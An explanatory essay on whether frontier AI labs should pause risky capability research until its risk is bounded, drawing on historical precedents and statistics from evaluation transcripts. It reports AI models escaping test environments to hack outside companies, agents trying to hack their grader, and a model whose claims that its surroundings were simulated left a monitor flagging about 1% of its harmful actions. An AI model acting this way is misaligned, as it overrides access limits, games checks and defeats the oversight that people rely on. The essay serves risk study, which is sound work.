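# Should frontier AI labs pause dangerous capability research until its risks can be quantified?

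## What would it mean to pause research until its risk is quantified?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Much of their work before releasing a product is capability research, which aims to make models more able or to find out how able they already are. Some of this research could cause serious harm while the model is still inside the company. Under one proposal, called a conditional pause, a lab would hold off on a risky piece of research until it could show, with well-founded confidence, that the risk was below a limit agreed in advance.

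Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, brought an early version of the idea to a wide public. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted labs to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable, with confidence that was "well justified and increase[d] with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". They did not quantify the risk or the confidence.

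### How labs make and test a model

Developers start work on a new model by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run this material through a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights", whenever the network makes a mistake. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet ready for use.

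Post-training refines the base model. Its most important technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards some outputs and penalises others. People sometimes judge the outputs, but software can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Developers typically alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications.

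Some of the tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Labs often run them with safeguards reduced, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have done the task. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in its own tests, Anthropic said that running models without their usual cyber safeguards is standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

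Internal use comes next and often overlaps with testing. Staff use the unreleased model for programming, security monitoring and research. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this stage internal deployment. It can last a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing that the model existed. After this stage, the developer releases the model to selected customers or to everyone.

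### Where harm can occur before release

Pretraining is probably the least hazardous stage in itself, since the model only predicts data and takes no action in the world. But pretraining creates capabilities that later stages can unlock, and weights that somebody could steal.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding the results. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had considered its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments the highest-risk workloads, because both can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A characteristic failure of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, for instance by cheating on an assessment or doing damage on the way to its goal. Nolan (2026)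 reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as one source of that year's security incidents.

Harm during testing has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column about what seems to be the same episode, says it happened during a training run and adds that the agents tried to break into the program that was grading them. The difference matters little for the question of harm, because a model with tools can reach outside systems during either training or testing. In another case, Anthropic staff had told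 Claude, the company's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

Among the risks of using a model inside the lab, Delaney and colleagues distinguish harmful actions the model takes on its own from misuse by employees or contractors. Either could lead to sabotage of the lab's research (including the training of later models), catastrophic misuse such as the development of a biological weapon, or an unauthorised copy of the weights. A stolen copy is especially hard to remedy because the developer no longer controls it and whoever holds it can remove its safety training.

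### What a lab can pause

A pause halts a specific activity until a stated condition is met, so its effects depend heavily on which activity is halted. In the narrowest version, a lab holds back one large training run while smaller ones continue. A lab can also suspend one class of tests, such as cyberattack evaluations of unreleased models, and go on training. But dangerous capability evaluations supply much of the evidence for any estimate of risk, so a lab that keeps training without them will know less about its models as they become more capable.

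Another candidate for a pause is using a model to build its successor. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build more capable systems, which then help build the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pausing only this use would slow work on the next model but not stop it, and people could still use the existing model for everything else.

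Even the widest pause covers only frontier development. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, makes the same point about the current debate, noting that people could keep using today's chatbots if labs stopped building anything more powerful. But it is harder to define what to pause than it was in 2023. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a pause on the largest pretraining runs alone would miss much of the progress.

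In 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended some tests and some higher-risk training environments that summer. In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

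### Risk, bounds and confidence

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people, following an international guide for safety standards. A risk estimate needs both. A 1 in 10 chance that 100 people die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a million people die both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but many people would want a stricter rule for the second.

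A useful statement of risk therefore has to name the harm as well as its probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) offers a template: the probability that cyber misuse causes more than X billion dollars of damage, or more than Y deaths, is at most Z%. Z is a risk bound, meaning an upper limit, so the true probability may be far lower.

Confidence in a risk ceiling is separate from the ceiling itself. Suppose a lab's safety team says of a planned experiment, "The probability of a serious break-in outside the lab is below 1 in 1,000, and we are 95% sure of that." The 1 in 1,000 is an upper bound on the experiment's risk, while the 95% describes the evidence and reasoning behind that bound. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster who is wrong one time in 20 when predicting sun can report 95% confidence,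 which describes the reliability of the forecasting.

When a test can be repeated many times under similar conditions, simple arithmetic relates the upper bound on a system's failure rate to the confidence in that bound. If a system failed with probability 1 in 1,000 on each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. Passing 2,995 trials without a failure therefore supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same record supports only a weaker bound of about 1 in 650.

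This is the classical sense of confidence, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares with a Bayesian one. In the Bayesian sense, 95% is the assessor's degree of belief that the bound holds, given the test results and what the assessor already had reason to believe. The paper also warns that assuming independent trials can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In the extreme case, where one success guarantees the next, thousands of clean trials provide no more evidence than one. This concern applies to AI because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass any number of them.

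The remaining 5% chance that the team's argument is wrong can matter more than the bound. Suppose the probability of a break-in could be as high as 1 in 10 in that case. The overall probability could then reach 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595, or roughly 1 in 170, which is almost six times the stated ceiling. High confidence is also hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each one.

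The best-known numbers in the public debate are estimates of the risk from AI as a whole. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and adds that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hinton's figure is one person's judgement and gives no upper bound on the risk of any particular experiment.

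### The three demands

The proposal first requires an upper bound on the probability that a specific activity will cause a specific harm, and a statement of how much confidence the evidence justifies in that bound.

Pausing until risk is quantified also requires a limit set in advance. Risk managers call this an acceptance criterion, and Ziosi and colleagues place it in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Otherwise, a lab that had already seen its own estimate and paid for the computing power could choose a limit just above that estimate. The criterion also needs a minimum level of confidence, or a lab could meet it with a very low bound that nobody much believes. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not set such limits alone, since food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own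 products' safety. They also recommend a margin for uncertainty. Company policies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards.

The remaining demand is that the lab pause the work until the bound is at or below the limit. A lab can meet the limit by lowering the risk, for example with stronger isolation or a smaller experiment, or by gathering better evidence that the risk was already low. The pause ends when the evidence is good enough, whereas the 2023 letter set a minimum length of time. The burden of proof falls on the lab, so a lab that cannot produce a bound has to wait. Someone might agree that labs should estimate their risks, and even agree on a limit, but still reject this demand.

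### The range of positions

Some people want to stop the technology entirely. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by more than 134,000 people, comes close to this position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Others would pause on a narrower condition. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations, its developer pauses certain research, other developers pause related work, and all of them resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. Requiring quantified risk is a similar but stricter proposal, because research would be paused by default until there is a satisfactory bound on its risk, even if no model has failed a test.

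Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow development under common rules. These would include putting outside evaluators inside the labs and barring labs from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI has agreed that pacing is needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

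A lighter approach lets labs proceed as long as they report the risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take this approach. They require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to follow their own plans, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. Such reports need not contain a number. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises Anthropic as concluding that the sabotage risk from two of its models is "very low but not negligible".

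President Donald Trump would keep the current approach, which in practice means letting the companies race and trusting them to slow down if the work becomes dangerous. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

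## Why bound the risk before the work begins?

The argument for placing the burden of proof on the lab, as a conditional pause does, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the harms that the work could cause are irreversible.
2. Most of the people at risk have not agreed to it.
3. The lab collects much of the gain if the work goes well, while other people bear most of the loss if it goes badly.
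4. A check made after the work has started comes too late to prevent the harm.
5. Therefore, whoever wants to go ahead must first show that the risk is below an agreed limit.

### How well the premises hold up

Irreversibility alone proves little, since every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient who would have lived if an AI model had helped chemists find a drug a year sooner. Some research is different because of how much it could destroy. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) starts from two standard assumptions of risk analysis, that sensible people are averse to risk and that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad for society as one. On those assumptions, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120. This argument applies to some AI experiments but not to many others.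 Hugging Face could largely repair the damage from the July 2026 break-in, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or an engineered virus that has begun to spread.

People also commonly bear risks they haven't consented to. Governments license lorries without polling the towns they drive through, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto. Societies mostly use public rules instead of individual consent. Lack of consent is therefore a weak reason to forbid risky research, but a fairly good reason for someone other than the researchers to set the limit. Kent, a physicist, complained that in his field the acceptable risk of catastrophe depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory's managers chose to consult.

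The uneven split of gains and losses is easiest to see with money. A company can lose at most what it owns. If a firm worth $500 billion risks doing $5 trillion of damage to others, the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it pay for more than a tenth of that damage. The split is less uneven in other respects, since users and patients share in the gains from AI, and in the very worst cases the lab's staff would die along with everyone else. But a researcher who fears only for family and colleagues is still ignoring the risk to billions of other people.

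A check made after the work begins may come too late if the harm arrives without warning. Drug developers start with small doses because early side effects usually give warning of worse ones. Much of the evidence about an AI model's dangers likewise comes from training and testing it, so no lab could meet a rule that required all the evidence before any of the work. A lab can partly solve this problem by working in stages. It bounds the risk of a small step, takes it, and uses the results to bound the risk of the next. This works only if the small steps resemble the large ones, and it would fail if capability jumped suddenly.

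Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because none of them covers the harm from waiting. A pause postpones most of the benefits of research and destroys only some of them, so we should compare the loss from the delay, *D*, with the loss from a catastrophe, *L*. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than *D*/*L*. Suppose that a three-month delay would lead to 1,000 deaths and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The lab should then wait if doing so would reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8 million. This makes a strong case for waiting when the possible loss is enormous, but only if the pause reduces the risk. If its only effect is that a different company runs the experiment, the pause has no benefit to offset the harm from waiting.

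### Does precaution forbid almost everything?

The argument is a version of the precautionary principle. In a weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. The conditional pause fits a stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A group of scientists and activists endorsed that form at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998.

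The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle would paralyse anyone who applied it consistently, because almost every activity carries some risk of serious harm, and so does almost every restriction. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its makers prove it safe leaves patients without a treatment that might help them. Similarly, a lab that pauses may delay tools that would have protected hospitals from cyberattacks, and nobody can prove in advance that the delay is safe.

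Defenders of precaution usually respond by narrowing the principle. Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply a strict rule only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, when one possible outcome is unacceptable, and when they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Frontier AI arguably meets the first two. The third is disputed because many supporters of rapid development care a great deal about the gains they expect, such as curing diseases and ending poverty.

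Another reply is that a limit above zero still allows work whose risk is low enough. Kent considered the objection that strict limits on catastrophic risk would make progress impossible. He accepted that they might delay or rule out some interesting experiments. But regulators already held nuclear waste sites to risks of around one in a million a year, and nobody had identified the activities that a stricter rule for catastrophes would stop. If it turned out that nobody could apply such a rule consistently, he wrote, that would be the time to reconsider it.

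The rule also needs a test of plausibility, because people can imagine almost any experiment leading to catastrophe, and a single critic could otherwise stop any of them. A sensible version would shift the burden of proof only after somebody had described a credible route from the work to the harm. The incidents of 2026 showed that there is a credible route to break-ins by AI models, but experts still disagree about whether the proposed routes to human extinction are credible.

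These replies show that the principle is not absurd, but they do not show that scientists can bound a risk before they start work. Four episodes from other sciences give some idea of whether they can.

### Trinity: a limit without a probability

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb wondered whether a single explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the episode to the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller had asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and causing more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

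According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they did not pause the work while they tried to establish how large the risk was.

The famous number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. In her account, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

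No known calculation produced such a figure. The fullest account of the physics is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. They nevertheless called for further work, because the argument was complex and rested on little experimental evidence.

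Bethe always denied that anyone had calculated odds. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in 1976. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". He had earlier told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Compton lived until 1962 and apparently never corrected the article.

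Jason Matheny, then director of the policy institute CSET, used Trinity as a warning about AI and other new technologies, saying that the physicists did the calculations only after the test. LA-602 does date from 1946, but Bethe remembered doing the first calculations in 1942 and being completely certain before the explosion. Bethe shared Matheny's general view that risks should be assessed beforehand. Bethe (1946) judged the existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", partly because they heated the surrounding air far less than the centre of a star, where the same elements take millions of years to burn. But he considered a new and detailed study essential before any improved bomb was tested.

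The physicists did assess the risk in advance. They argued from well-tested theory that the reaction could not sustain itself, which was more useful than a probability. Separately, if Buck's account is right, Compton alone chose a tolerable risk for the whole world, and the public learned of his limit 14 years later. The physicist Max Tegmark has since urged AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant".

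### Recombinant DNA: containment in place of a number

The biologists who first combined DNA from different organisms had no theory as good as nuclear physics. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined the DNA of a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but held back when other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape.

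In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, 2025). Many biologists protested, but Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

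About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted experiments into four grades of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each grade to a level of containment, but set no numerical limit on risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledges that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". At the lowest level of containment, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and passed the exhaust air through filters or an incinerator. The participants planned to start with strict rules and relax them as knowledge improved.

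The agreement ended the pause for most of the work, though some scientists at the meeting opposed it. A few experiments had to wait because no existing containment seemed good enough, including those that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into official guidelines in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

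The pause also gave biologists time to find a way to reduce the risk. At the meeting, they realised they could build bacteria and plasmids that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, and they expected this to improve safety by many orders of magnitude. An AI lab can likewise use a pause to make an experiment safer, even if it never determines exactly how dangerous the original plan was.

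The fears proved excessive. Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health, so a critic of pauses could fairly count Asilomar as a false alarm. But the biologists could not have known that in 1974, and the moratorium held up a limited set of experiments for about seven months. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks but had no data, and that caution had been sensible. Scheffler (2025) even argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules on recombinant DNA around Boston helped the area's biotechnology industry operate.

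*Scientific slop*, a 2026 article about AI and genetics, criticises Asilomar for giving little voice to ethicists and the public, and says that most of the restrictions disappeared within a decade as competition grew. AI Impacts links the loosening to the good safety record. Both could have contributed. The original plan was to relax the rules in response to evidence, but if labs dropped them because rivals were catching up, that would be a warning for AI.

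### Particle colliders: a number without a limit

The physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York came closest to what a conditional pause requires. In 1999 they were preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in a published comment that such machines might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter. Wilczek called a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the story. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

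The worst case was a stable, negatively charged strangelet, which would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow, possibly until it had consumed the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) found several independent reasons in physics to think that this could not happen. It also checked the theory against evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck for about five billion years in collisions similar to those planned at RHIC.

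About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface at energies that could make strangelets. Let *p* be the probability that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, and assume that only one in a million would survive being slowed down by the lunar soil. About 10²² × *p* dangerous strangelets should then have survived there. Since the Moon still exists, *p* is presumably no higher than about 10⁻²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total risk would be no more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

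Other assumptions about which collisions count give very different bounds. The last column below shows each bound multiplied by a world population of six billion, the figure Kent uses.

| Lunar collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
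| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | No useful bound |

Brookhaven did not pause, and the machine began operating in 2000. Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to delay it. They took the first row of the table very seriously because they thought lower energies were more likely to make strangelets and iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. They declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

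Kent objected less to the physics than to how people used the numbers. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The phrase was dropped after Kent criticised it, but as he understood it, the US government had already approved the experiment partly on the strength of that version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. A separate group, whose leader also headed the safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive a bound of 1 in 50 million, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population and found that it allowed for 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader called the multiplication "absurd".

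Kent did not believe the risk was anywhere near these bounds, and thought it might well be zero. But he argued that a bound is reassuring enough on its own only if people would still go ahead knowing the risk was exactly that high. British rules did not tolerate a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people with radioactive waste. He calculated that a consistent limit for killing the world's population would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, far below any bound in the table.

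The bounds also came without a stated level of confidence. Kent noted that they correspond to an expected total of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, the expected total would have to be about three (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), which would triple every bound in the table. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), described ways in which the bounds could fail to cover strangelets with unlucky properties.

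Jaffe and colleagues replied, in effect, that sufficiently strange assumptions can defeat any bound based on evidence, and that the assumptions needed here bent the laws of physics. They rested their case on theory and treated the Moon as supporting evidence. That is reasonable, but it means the bound did not determine whether to proceed. Because no limit on acceptable risk had been agreed beforehand, some physicists could read a bound as proof of safety while Kent found the same bound alarming. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set the limit well before anyone planned to run the experiment.

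Even simple numbers can be misreported. The published version of Kent's paper mistakenly gave one of the bounds as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and he corrected it only in 2015. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that an earlier legal article had repeated the mistake.

### Gain-of-function research: a pause without a bound

The closest precedent for a long official pause comes from virology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial experiments make dangerous viruses deadlier or easier to catch. Virologists do these experiments partly to learn which natural strains to watch. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets.

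In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more able to spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to resume.

Scientists had already tried to quantify the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that one laboratory working for a year on a virulent, easily transmitted flu virus had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier responded with an estimate of less than 1 in 30 billion a year for his own laboratory. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, largely because Lipsitch and Inglesby used general records of laboratory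 accidents, while Fouchier assumed that the special precautions at his laboratory greatly reduced the risk.

The government commissioned an independent assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which completed it in 2016. Gryphon compared the altered viruses with natural ones and identified which changes would add most to the danger. But it concluded that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would infect staff. Gryphon could therefore rank experiments by risk but could not put a reliable upper bound on the total.

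The pause ended in December 2017 without a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Instead, the US health department adopted a review process for research that might create or enhance a potential pandemic virus. A panel of experts judged whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. After three years, officials had better information about relative risks and a review procedure, but they still relied on judgement to make the final decision.

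The government changed course again on 5 May 2025. The day before a broader oversight policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a replacement policy. The order also ended funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline that September. Funding could resume once the new rules were in place, with no requirement that anyone estimate the risk first. A pause of this kind can drag on for reasons unrelated to safety, or end without anyone knowing more about the danger.

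### How AI research differs

In the four cases, no researchers waited for a numerical bound, compared it with a preset limit and then proceeded. AI labs would have to do this under harder conditions. The physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven could rely on theories that had held up through decades of experiments. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and no theory of intelligence as firm as nuclear physics. They also have no natural evidence like the Moon, which had survived an enormous number of similar collisions. New frontier models are built to do things that earlier models could not, so the record of earlier models is only a partial guide.

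AI is closer to biology in this respect, and the Asilomar method of matching containment to a rough grade of risk seems easier to copy than the collider calculations. But containing an AI model is a different problem because, unlike a weakened bacterium, a model may look for a way out of the laboratory, and OpenAI's models found one in July 2026.

Competition is also stronger among frontier AI labs. Brookhaven had no rival about to run the same experiment. The biologists of 1974 formed a fairly small community, and many depended on public grants, which gave the NIH guidelines force. The physicists of the 1940s, however, believed they were in a race, and they kept working while they checked the danger. Frontier labs compete with one another and with labs in other countries, and no single funder can stop them all. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall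 (2025) discuss Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month after the meeting.

Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work for newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest so often affected them. The biologists stopped before their discovery had created an industry. They gave up some time and perhaps some scientific priority, and the public trusted them more for it. A frontier lab that pauses has already raised money from investors and paid for computing power, and its own staff produce much of the evidence that would justify ending the pause.

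## Can the risk of a capability experiment be put into numbers?

AI labs have no evidence like the Moon's survival, but they keep transcripts of their tests. The simplest way to bound a risk is to count how often something has gone wrong, and labs can do that with these transcripts.

### Counting failures

If *n* independent runs with the same failure rate *p* all finish without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the earlier calculation, 2,995 clean trials supported a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

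A clean record is also limited evidence about a lab's next batch of work. If *p* is 3/*n*, another *n* runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A lab with 100,000 clean runs therefore cannot use that record alone to rule out a failure in the next 100,000. It would need about 30 million clean runs to bound the chance of any failure in that batch at 1%.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides data for such an estimate. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. If it had found no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the risk would have been about 1 in 47,000 per run. It found three incidents involving six runs, since four runs of one evaluation broke into the same company. Six runs give a rate of 1 in 23,500, with a 95% upper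 bound of about 1 in 12,000. Counting the three incidents instead would make the risk look smaller, with an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000.

It is hard to know which runs to count when calculating the rate. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving a seventh run, in transcripts it had missed in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Dividing seven by that total gives 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate of 1 in 23,500. But all four incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, with an unintended internet connection. If only runs with that fault count as comparable, the rate could be far higher than 1 in 23,500.

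The runs also differed from one another. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Still, because models differ, an average over past runs may not apply to the next experiment, which will usually involve a new model.

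The runs were also not independent. The four that attacked the same company did so because their fictional target happened to share its name with a real business. One configuration mistake can expose every run that uses the same set-up. If the 141,006 runs had used only 100 different set-ups, and the set-up decided the outcome, a record with no incidents would support an upper bound of only about 3% on the risk for the next set-up.

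Finally, a count includes only the failures that somebody notices. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses an AI model to read transcripts, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed this reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

Counting failures works best when they are frequent, visible and mild enough to survive. A lab can use counts to show that an evaluation set-up leaks or that a repair has helped, but not that catastrophe is very unlikely in a kind of experiment it has run only a few times.

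### Modelling the route to harm

When a disaster is too rare to count, engineers divide the route to it into steps and estimate each one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which combined the probabilities of many smaller failures to estimate the chance of a catastrophic one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt it to AI in six steps:

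1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
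5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation, drawing each quantity at random from its plausible range many thousands of times.

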